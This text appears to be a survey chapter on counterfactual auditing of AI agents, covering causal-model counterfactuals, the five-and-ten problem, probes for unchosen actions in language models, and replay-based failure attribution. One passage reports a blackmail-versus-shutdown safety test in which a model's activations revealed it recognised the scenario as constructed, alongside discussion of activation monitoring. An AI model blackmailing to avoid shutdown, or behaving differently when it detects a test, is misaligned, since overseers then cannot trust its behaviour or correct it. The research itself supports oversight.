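An archive of rejected branches shows what happened in copies of an environment, but an auditor often wants to know what would have happened to the actual customer, who cannot be copied. All five approaches assume that claims about unchosen actions can be right or wrong. Inside a deterministic planning model they clearly can, because the model gives each action one next state. Outside the model, whether such a claim is right depends on conditions that nobody recorded.

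### Pearl's three steps

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations for how each quantity in a situation comes about. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, write them as

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the quantities that directly cause Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for hidden conditions that also affect it. The model gives a probability for each hidden condition, but once these conditions are fixed, the equations leave nothing to chance. Pearl's procedure for answering a retrospective question has three steps:

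1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to update the probabilities of the hidden conditions.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the action with the alternative action, and leave the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equations again with the updated probabilities.

In the earlier example of a parcel lost in the post, abduction raised the probability of a wrong address from 10 to 53 per cent. Prediction with a courier in place of the post then gave the 47 per cent chance of delivery.

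The calculation had a single answer because the example specified how the hidden conditions worked, with a wrong address causing both services to fail. But an auditor may know only how often each service succeeds.

### Three models that fit every experiment

Suppose instead that the courier and the post each deliver half of all replacements. The agent sent a courier, who failed. Would the post have succeeded? Here are three models of the shop's deliveries:

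- **Shared luck.** Both services need the customer to be at home, which happens half the time.
- **Independent luck.** Each service has its own van, and each van breaks down half the time, regardless of the other.
- **Opposite luck.** The services share one van, and a coin toss each morning decides which of them gets it.

| | Shared luck | Independent luck | Opposite luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| both would deliver | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
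| only the courier would deliver | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| only the post would deliver | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| neither would deliver | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **courier's success rate** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **post's success rate** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **chance that the post would have succeeded, given that the courier failed** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Even if the shop assigned thousands of parcels to the two services at random, all three models would predict the same results. Each parcel goes by only one service, so the experiment measures the two success rates but not how the outcomes pair up for a single parcel. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a model that perfectly predicts the outcome probabilities for every action can leave this pairing undetermined.

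Other evidence can settle the question. The auditor could find out whether the services share a van. The shop could also send the same customer two parcels on the same day, one by each service, as long as neither delivery affects the other.

Success rates do set limits on the answer. If the courier fails with probability f and the post succeeds with probability p, the chance that the post would have succeeded where the courier failed lies between

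max(0, (p − (1 − f)) / f) and min(1, p / f)

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives bounds of this form for step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. When both services succeed half the time, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. If the post delivers 90 per cent of parcels, the range narrows to 80 to 100 per cent. Out of 100 parcels, the courier fails to deliver 50 and the post fails to deliver ten. Even if all ten are among the courier's 50 failures, the post would have delivered the other 40 of those 50, or 80 per cent. In the wrong-address example, the success rates alone would have allowed anything from 47 to 100 per cent. The answer was at the bottom of the range because everything that stopped the courier also stopped the post.

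There may also be cases where no fact exists about what an unchosen action would have done. A structural causal model treats every hidden condition as already settled, including the state of a van that nobody used. If the post's van had a flat battery that morning, it is a fact that the post would have failed to deliver. But if a breakdown depended on a chance event during a journey the van never made, it is hard to see what could make "the post would have delivered" true or false. The auditor can then say only that delivery had a certain chance.

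### Choosing a model by assumption

Researchers who want a single number often use a *Gumbel-max* model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose. It draws a random number gⱼ for each possible outcome j from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome is the one with the highest score:

Y = argmaxⱼ [ln P(Y = j | x) + gⱼ]

where x is the situation and the action. This reproduces the correct probabilities for every action. For a counterfactual, a program samples random numbers that could have produced the observed outcome, keeps them, substitutes the probabilities for the alternative action, and checks which outcome now scores highest.

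The model satisfies a condition called *counterfactual stability*. An observed outcome i can change to j only if the alternative action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. If the courier and the post each succeed half the time, switching between them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model implies that when the courier failed, the post would have failed too. If the post instead succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the model gives it an 80 per cent chance of having delivered the parcel.

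Both answers are at the bottom of their ranges. This always happens with two possible outcomes, because under the model a different action would have changed as little as possible. An auditor who uses the model to estimate the harm from a bad choice will get the lowest figure that the success rates allow.

Oberst and Sontag defend stability because it excludes some strange answers. Without it, a model can imply that the alternative action would have changed the outcome from one whose probability the action leaves unchanged to one it makes less likely. But they acknowledge that no data can distinguish a Gumbel-max model from others with the same outcome probabilities. A Gumbel-max model can also give odd answers when there are three or more outcomes. In a small example by Lally and colleagues, a system could have moved to a certain state but did not. The model then put the chance of reaching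 that state from a different starting point at 65 per cent, up from 60. Lally and colleagues exclude such answers with a further assumption, which data cannot confirm either.

A counterfactual can be useful to a reviewer even when it is false. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluations rated the new policy above the original, although it was worse. They then used the Gumbel-max model to pick out the tenth of cases in which a patient had died but, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose. A reviewer who compared that prediction with the patient's full chart could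 have found the mistake.

### Searching for a better history

After a long run, an auditor may want to know which few decisions mattered most. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) gives an algorithm that searches for the best alternative history that differs from the real one in at most k actions. The algorithm works backwards from the end. For each combination of state, remaining steps and remaining changes, it compares repeating the action actually taken with using one change on the best other action. It predicts the results with a Gumbel-max model updated on what happened at each step.

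They applied it to records of 73 people treated for depression over 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The actions were the topics therapists chose for the sessions. Changing up to three topics made little difference to the expected outcome for most patients, but improved it by more than 3 per cent for a fifth of patients. For one patient the expected improvement was 9.5 per cent. The algorithm suggested replacing some sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient's depression began to worsen. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial found this sensible. But Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the usefulness of such explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

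A more cautious search accepts a change only if it works under many causal models. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, look for the fewest action changes that would reach a target in the worst case, and also allow for errors in probabilities estimated from data. In one run of a grid game, the player ended up in a fire. Changing one action would have kept the player out of the fire in most of the alternative histories, but the player would not have reached the goal in any of them. With two changes, the player would have reached it in more than 60 per cent. The number of decisions to blame therefore depends on whether the auditor asks about avoiding disaster or about reaching the goal.

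In these experiments, the Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed. An auditor who relied on it might blame one decision when changing that decision alone would not reliably have helped. The cautious method also assumes stability, so it can miss possibilities that arise in causal models that violate it. When results are very unpredictable, its ranges may be too wide to be useful. In the 2025 study, the average range for a counterfactual probability was about 8 percentage points wide in a predictable version of the grid game and 55 points wide in an unpredictable one.

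### Learning from the outcome

Physical systems sometimes justify a stronger assumption. Suppose a storm delays the shop's deliveries. The courier usually takes one day but took three, and the post usually takes three days. If the storm adds two days to any delivery, the post would have taken five. *Counterfactual World Models* applies the same arithmetic to learned world models:

ŷ(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a)

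Here y is the observed outcome of action a, μ is the model's average prediction, and ŷ(a′) is the estimated outcome of the alternative action a′. The observed outcome includes the effect of the hidden disturbance, and the model predicts the effect of changing the action. The method needs no extra training.

This reasoning requires the disturbance to *add* to the action's effect. If the storm had tripled every delivery time, the courier would still have taken three days, but the post would have taken nine. The courier's delay fits both explanations. For a boat pushed by its engine and a hidden current, addition is a good approximation over short periods, because the two forces affect each other only through the change in position they have already caused, which is small at first.

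The researchers tested the method in simulators, including a robot hand and an underwater vehicle. A planner saw the outcome of one action under a hidden disturbance, then received a goal that a different action would have reached in the same event. The researchers reran the event with the same disturbance to test the command it chose. The planner succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events, depending on the task and the image encoder. With the same world model but without the observed outcome, it succeeded in 9 to 25 per cent. A planner that knew the simulator's exact rules, but not which disturbance had occurred, succeeded in 14 to 23 per cent. In these tests, observing the outcome therefore helped more than knowing the exact rules.

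The method fails when its assumption is false. When the researchers made the disturbance scale the robot hand's commands instead of adding to them, the corrected predictions explained only 6 to 11 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, while the uncorrected predictions explained 41 to 42 per cent. The correction also failed when the disturbance determined whether a pusher touched a block. Ordinary records can sometimes show signs of such a problem, but they cannot rule it out.

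### What the agent itself would have done

An auditor may also ask what an agent would have chosen in a different situation. When the agent is a language model, the answer depends partly on the random numbers it uses to pick each token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this sampling with a Gumbel-max model and reuses the random numbers for the altered text. This tends to preserve the original words, but it may not preserve the decision. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text game in which an agent picks option 2, to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Reusing the random numbers makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious. They propose carrying over the meaning of the action instead, such as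 whether it was cautious or brave, which makes the result depend on how someone chooses the categories.

The problem becomes harder when an agent reasons about its own unchosen actions. In the calculations so far, somebody outside the model changes the action. But an agent that is part of the world it reasons about may be able to predict its own choice, and it would then consider the alternatives impossible. If it is certain that it will not take an action, it cannot calculate the probability of an outcome given that action, because it would have to divide by the action's probability, which is zero.

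Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent A and its universe U are short programs, and the agent can reason about the code of both. The universe simply pays whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

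If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks safe, since the ten is obviously better. But in standard logic, a statement "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement that taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 0. The trouble arises as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
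2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P itself. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

The logic contains no mistake. The agent rejects the ten because of a conditional that is true only because it rejects the ten. It never takes the ten, so it never sees the payment that would show that the conditional is a bad guide to action. An auditor who read only the agent's reasoning would find a valid proof that the ten was worthless. They would have to read the universe's code, which pays 10 to anyone who takes the ten, to see the problem.

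An ordinary planner avoids this trap because it treats its action as a free input, but it can fall into a milder version. If the shop's agent wrongly believes that couriers lose most parcels, it will never use a courier, so its records will never contain the deliveries that would correct the belief.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several replies, each with a cost:

- **Look for short proofs first.** An agent that acts on the first proof it finds about both actions will take the ten here, because the sensible proof is very short. But if the universe's code is more complicated, the sensible proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, and the agent may find the misleading one first.
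- **Make the agent uncertain about its own action.** This avoids dividing by zero, but the predictions may still be absurd. An agent that always turns left might expect to turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then judge the right-hand path by what happens to malfunctioning agents.
- **Force the agent to experiment.** If it sometimes takes a random action that it could not foresee, it can learn what each action leads to. Some of these actions will be costly, and a surprise may not have the same effect as a habit. One random refund for an expensive order costs the shop the price of that order, while a known policy of such refunds could attract false claims.
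- **Look at the problem from outside.** A designer can separate the agent from its surroundings and ask what each possible choice would lead to. Holtman's edited planning worlds depend on a boundary of this kind. But someone has to draw it, and this is difficult when the surroundings contain copies of the agent or people who can predict what it will do.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how an agent inside the world should evaluate actions it will not take. They use the choice between two bills to illustrate this problem, and do not expect real machines to get stuck on it.

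### What an auditor can claim

An auditor is outside the agent and can usually treat its action as a variable. How much they can conclude about the failed courier then depends on their evidence.

If the shop has a simulator, the auditor can restore the decision point, simulate sending the parcel by post, and report that it arrives in the simulator. Anyone with the same program can check this claim. But reusing the same random numbers does not make the result a fact about the real parcel. Whether the program uses one random number for both services or a separate number for each determines whether it treats their luck as shared or independent. A programmer may have made that choice without noticing, so the auditor should report it with the result.

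With only the success rates, the auditor can give a range for the chance that the post would have succeeded. If the range is 80 to 100 per cent, the auditor can conclude that choosing the courier probably caused the customer to miss a delivery. A range of 0 to 100 per cent supports no conclusion, but giving it is more honest than giving a number from an unstated model. If a decision requires a single figure, the auditor can state the assumption beside it, as in "the post had no chance, if whatever stopped the courier would have stopped the post too".

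The auditor needs only the forecast to judge whether the agent chose sensibly, and experiments can test that forecast. With equal success rates, the agent had no reason to expect more from the post.

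## Whether language models represent the actions they do not choose

An experiment can show that a refund was a sensible choice without showing that the shop's agent compared it with any alternatives. If the agent is a language model that answers a complaint with only the word "refund" and writes no reasoning, an overseer can look for the alternatives only in the model's activations.

Some researchers conclude from probing a language model's activations that it can represent several options before it chooses one. Others suspect that the probe itself constructs the alternatives. A prompt that lists a courier's price leaves traces of that price in the activations, and a probe with enough training may combine such traces into an alternative that the model never put together.

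### Two rhymes before the line is written

Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced how it wrote the next line, which ended in "rabbit". They split its activations into *features*, each of which roughly corresponds to a concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for a word they chose, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

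The same researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia were the most prominent, but features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia. After the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about poor appetite, which is common in bile duct disorders.

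These are the most direct signs that a language model can have two options active at once. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and the medical example is a single case. Both experiments also weakened the model's first choice, which shows what the model does without it but not whether the second option influenced the original decision.

### Measuring information about an unused route

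Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives without training a probe to identify them. They trained small language models to find a route through a network of numbered nodes from a randomly ordered list of its links. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. When a model wrote one correct route, the researchers measured how much its activations on the prompt revealed about the other.

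Activations are too large and detailed to compare directly. The researchers therefore trained a second network to compress each set of activations into one of a fixed list of codes, from which a decoder could roughly rebuild the original. They compressed the routes in the same way, and then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

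I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose there are two codes for activations and two for routes, and each occurs half the time. If all four pairs are equally common, knowing the activation code does not help predict the route code, and the mutual information is zero. If each activation code always occurs with the same route code, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it occurs with that route code 80 per cent of the time, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

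The table shows the information about the unused correct route divided by the information about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations revealed more about the correct route than about the decoy.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: solved | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| predict several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

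The models therefore kept information about a correct answer they did not give, though this information was much less distinct on long routes. Merely storing a copy of the prompt would not explain this, because the prompt also contained the decoy's links. But the result does not show that a model treated the second route as an option, because it might solve the puzzle by marking every node from which the goal can be reached, including those on both correct routes.

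The task affected how far ahead the activations encoded the model's choices. On short routes, they contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the activations contained only about a fifth as much information about the choice of token ten places later as about the next token.

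These models had learned one narrow task. The measure is an average over many puzzles, so an auditor cannot use it to identify which alternative a model represented in a particular case.

### What reasoning does to the plan

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a goal. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations just before and just after its written reasoning. The decoder had to predict all ten moves at once, so it could not build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses.

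The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, but these were still poor. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

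The model's representation of its surroundings also became harder to decode. A probe that identified the contents of each square was about 75 per cent accurate before reasoning and 60 per cent after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations away from the map and the long route and towards the next action. If so, an overseer who records activations only when the model acts would miss much of what the model represented earlier.

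The decoder learned from the moves the agent actually made, so it recovered traces of the chosen plan, not of rival plans. The researchers also did not establish that these traces guided the agent. They replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The agent's choices shifted only when the researchers replaced activations in all the layers together, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it gave its action.

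### Information that the model does not use

A simpler version of the rhyming experiment has since shown how common such a gap can be. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran it on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In all three families the probes did better on larger models, which on its own would suggest that larger models plan their rhymes at the line break.

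The researchers then replaced the line-break activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the new line to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In every other model, it had almost no effect. Those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information at the line break, although it was accurate. That information may have been there only because the line break attends to the word before it.

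Gemma-3-27B began to rely on the line break at around its 30th layer. Five of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and the true rate could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent, but the contrast with the other models is large.

*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is universal. In many models, steering activations at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. According to Ma and Rui, the effective place to intervene in most of the study's open models was the last word of the first line itself. A model that attends to "fright" as it writes the next line will choose words that lead to "night",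 whether or not it has selected "night" in advance. A model that only attends back in this way may have no list of candidate endings for an auditor to inspect.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded the next paragraph from a small model's activations at the paragraph break, and did about as well as someone who had seen that paragraph's first five tokens. They warn that a sufficiently complex decoder might infer a plan the model does not have, and that a decoder's failure does not rule out a plan.

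### Content, computation and influence

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, turns these warnings into a method. The paper starts from recordings of rats at a fork in a maze. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, swept ahead along one path and then sometimes along the other before the rat moved. Sion asks what evidence would justify a similar claim about a language model, and separates three things that people tend to run together:

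- **Content:** the activations contain information about where an option would lead.
- **Computation:** the model constructs or updates that information, for instance by following the branch step by step.
- **Influence:** the information helps to determine the choice.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. For example, the shop's agent might encode the courier's delivery time in its activations because the prompt mentioned it, without working out what would happen if it used the courier.

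Sion tested only for content. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, read the rules of a small artificial world and chose between two actions, A and B. Each action led to a reward along a separate path of up to four steps. Three other models had scored close to chance on a screening test and failed it, so a probe's failure on them would have meant little. Gemma passed easily, although it chose correctly in only 48 of the 60 four-step worlds.

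The probe's original target was the last node on the path not taken. In all 300 pilot worlds, that node had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so anyone could find it without following a path. Sion changed the target to the node two steps along the unchosen path, with six candidates. The probe had to be right in both of two worlds that differed in the unchosen path, and guessing would achieve this about 2.8 per cent of the time.

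The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs that Sion had kept sealed until the method was final. A much simpler method that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

The failure was better evidence about the probe than about Gemma. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed code for its name, regardless of context, so it could not identify even the nodes that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. Sion then represented each candidate by Gemma's activations at its name in the prompt. The best version found the unchosen node in both worlds for about 69 per cent of the pairs in the development data.

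### Finding the unchosen option by elimination

The probe could have succeeded without detecting the unchosen branch, because only two nodes lay two steps from the start, one on each path. A probe that could recognise the chosen node could identify the other by elimination. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it was right in both worlds for 81.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 68.8 per cent for the probe.

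The shop's overseer could make the same mistake. If the agent can only refund or resend, the overseer can use a probe that detects the coming refund to label "resend" as the rejected alternative. That label will be right every time, even if the agent never considered a resend. More data would not show whether the agent considered it, because the probe's output would be the same either way.

An experiment can fix this by changing the unchosen branch while holding constant everything that could reveal it by elimination. Suppose an agent handling a complaint can give a refund or send a replacement from a north or south depot. Only the north depot has the item in stock in one version of the complaint, and only the south depot has it in the other. A refund is the better choice in both versions, and the agent gives one. The probe has to identify which depot could have supplied the replacement.

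Consider a decoder that receives only the agent's choice and the representations of the two depots, all identical in the two versions. It must give the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Guessing at random does not help. If the decoder picks north with probability q in each version, its expected accuracy is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

Sion proves this limit of 50 per cent for any decoder that receives only the unchanged inputs. A probe that exceeds this limit must be using information from what changed. Exceeding it would not prove that the model had simulated the branch, because the model might have processed the difference between the full prompts in some other way.

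In Sion's worlds, two nodes on the unchosen branch replaced the depots. One led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two swapped roles between worlds. The prompt named both nodes before it gave the altered rules. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at those earlier names could not depend on the alteration. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found the activations bitwise identical.

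Sion scored the probe on each world separately, against a chance rate of 50 per cent. The original plan was to count the pairs in which the probe was right both times, assuming that chance would give 25 per cent. But a probe that always gives opposite answers for the two worlds, and picks at random which world gets which answer, is right about both half the time. In simulations, the original test gave a false positive for such a probe every time.

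| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| first node on the chosen branch | 88.6% | 8.3% |
| continuation of the chosen branch | 75.6% | 50% |
| continuation of the unchosen branch, rules altered after the names | 52.1% | 50% |
| continuation of the unchosen branch, rules altered before the names | 70.3% | 50% |

The first two rows check that the probe worked. The third row is the main result, and it is compatible with guessing, since a probe with no information would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.18). In the fourth row, the activations at the names could reflect the altered rules, and the probe did much better. A decoder that used only those activations did not, so the signal seems to come from combining them with the activations just before the answer. Sion examined this condition only after the planned analyses, so the result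 still needs to be confirmed.

### Why failing to find an alternative does not show it is absent

The 52.1 per cent result applies to one kind of probe, reading one position in one model. Gemma might have represented the unchosen continuation elsewhere, or in a form that this probe could not use. The first check in the table shows how easily a probe can miss information that is in the activations. With about 218 training worlds, the probe identified the first node on the chosen branch only 39 per cent of the time. With 852, it reached 75 per cent, and with more data still, 89 per cent.

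The analysis could also have missed a weak signal. Sion estimated that if the true advantage over guessing were about 2 percentage points, a new test with 600 sets of worlds would have only a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, and decided not to run one. The analysis also left out worlds where Gemma chose wrongly, which are the cases an auditor would most want to understand.

A probe that could decode the chosen continuation did not clearly detect the unchosen one under the strictest conditions. The branch Gemma chooses may stay more accessible than the one it rejects, but the most direct evidence for this is a comparison across only 26 sets of worlds.

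### Turning activations into text

Probes also miss any alternative that nobody trained them to look for. Tools that translate activations into ordinary language avoid this limitation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers trained both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Leaving out important information makes a good match harder, so training tends to make the descriptions more informative.

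Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the translated activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

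This is a belief about the situation rather than an unchosen action, and unchosen actions may be harder to translate. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The copy that writes them is also a language model, and it has learned what people usually do about missing parcels. It could add "considering a courier" to a description of a complaint, and the match would be no worse if the second copy ignored the phrase. An auditor would then read a plausible alternative that came from the copy writing the description.

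Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses a linear map to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Researchers calculate the map by averaging Jacobians, which measure how small changes in activations affect later values, over many positions in text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. Their version more reliably found intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

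Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in production. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are becoming more urgent as written reasoning reveals less, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor who finds an alternative action in a translation therefore has good reason to run a further test, but the translation is weak evidence by itself.

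### Changing an alternative and watching the choice

The decisive test would be to change the model's representation of one unchosen alternative, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the choice changes as predicted. Researchers have edited planned routes in Sokoban networks in this way. Sion includes such a test in the framework but has not run it.

Take the missing item with a battery again, where the agent chooses a £20 refund over a £22 courier. Researchers who had found where the model represents the courier's cost could edit that value and write down their predictions first:

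| Edit to the represented cost of the courier | Prediction if the agent compares costs |
|---|---|
| raise it from £22 to £30 | still a refund |
| lower it from £22 to £21 | still a refund |
| lower it from £22 to £15 | switch to the courier |

The second row tests whether the agent switches because it compares costs. An edit might instead make it switch by pushing the word "courier" towards the output, as steering often does. If the agent does compare costs, it should switch only when the represented cost of the courier falls below the cost of the refund. Lowering the refund from £20 to £16 should therefore lower the switching point to £16. Random edits of the same size should not produce this pattern.

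If the agent kept choosing the refund after every edit, the result would be harder to interpret. The courier's cost might have no influence on the choice, or the model might hold a second copy of it in another layer. Changing a single layer can have no effect, as was the case with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers should therefore make the same kind of edit to the refund's cost. If raising it from £20 to £30 makes the agent switch to the courier, the method works on the chosen option, and its failure on the courier's cost becomes informative.

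## Whether replaying a failure shows its cause and helps prevent the next

Overseers who want to know which step caused a failure often have the log of the run, but few can edit the model's activations. If they can restore the agent's environment to an earlier point, they can change one action, let the agent continue, and see whether it succeeds. Researchers have begun to use this kind of replay to test explanations of failures and to find out whether a model that explains failures well can also prevent them.

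### Naming the decisive step

*Failure attribution* is the task of finding the step that made a run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a step a *decisive error* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

t* = min {t : the run fails as it stands but succeeds if step t is corrected}

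Suppose the shop's agent opens an outdated policy at step 3, calculates a refund from it at step 8, and pays the wrong amount at step 9. Correcting any of these steps would have made the run succeed, so the decisive error is the earliest one, step 3.

The Who&When dataset uses a counterfactual definition of a failure's cause, but its labels come from three experts who read the logs. They spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own annotations. The best automatic method identified the labelled step 14.2 per cent of the time.

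Identifying the step that caused a failure is even harder in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 per cent. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, avoids such disagreements by starting from successful runs. One error was injected into each run and only the runs that then failed were kept, which gave 12,326 failures with known causes (*ReCast*, 2026). However, injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves.

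A method can also score well on such benchmarks without reading the runs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a benchmark from simulated customer service for airlines and shops. On three parts of the benchmark, a rule that always named the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. No step had made failure unavoidable, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

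The shortcut does not work everywhere. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rule of this kind scored 12 and 16 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule, and several published methods still do meaningfully better than that rule.

### Measuring where the chances fall

Replay can replace the label with a measurement. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents many times from different points in their own failed runs. If V(h_t) is the agent's chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is

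Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

For example, the shop agent's chance of success might start at 80 per cent, fall to 30 per cent when it opens the outdated policy, and fall to zero when it pays the refund. The first step accounts for five eighths of the loss and the second for three eighths. In other runs the chance falls gradually over many steps, and no single step is decisive.

They measured 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run, and asked four language models to name the first mistake in each. At 66 per cent of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The models named the step with the largest fall in only 7 of 188 answers. Two of the models also found mistakes in eight out of ten *successful* runs.

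These results do not prove that the models misread the logs, because the curve measures each step against what the agent usually does. If the shop's agent always opens the outdated policy, its chances of success are already low and do not fall when it opens the policy. To expose a habitual mistake, someone has to supply an action that the agent would not have taken.

### Four uses of replay

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use replay to produce training data. A model given the right answer proposes a correction at each step in turn, and they label the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive error. They use these labels, along with injected errors, to train a small model to find mistakes from the log alone.

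In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use replay to find repairs. Their method tries three replacements for a step and keeps the smallest edit that turns failure into success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7 per cent), but 354 of the repairs are on benchmarks where the method predicted the outcome of the edit instead of running the agent again.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to measure how much a step mattered. The program resamples the action rather than correcting it, then counts how often the bad outcome recurs. Bogdan and colleagues similarly resampled sentences of written reasoning.

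The fourth use is to check whether a repair method works. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built SymTrace, which restarts a system of several agents, feeds it the recorded replies from models and tools up to a chosen step, and then lets it run live. They also collected 536 failures on web tasks and tried the simplest remedy, starting again from the beginning with no guidance. This repaired 6.90 per cent of the failures within three attempts. Two methods that gave the agents criticism of their failed answers repaired fewer, 4.29 and 3.73 per cent.

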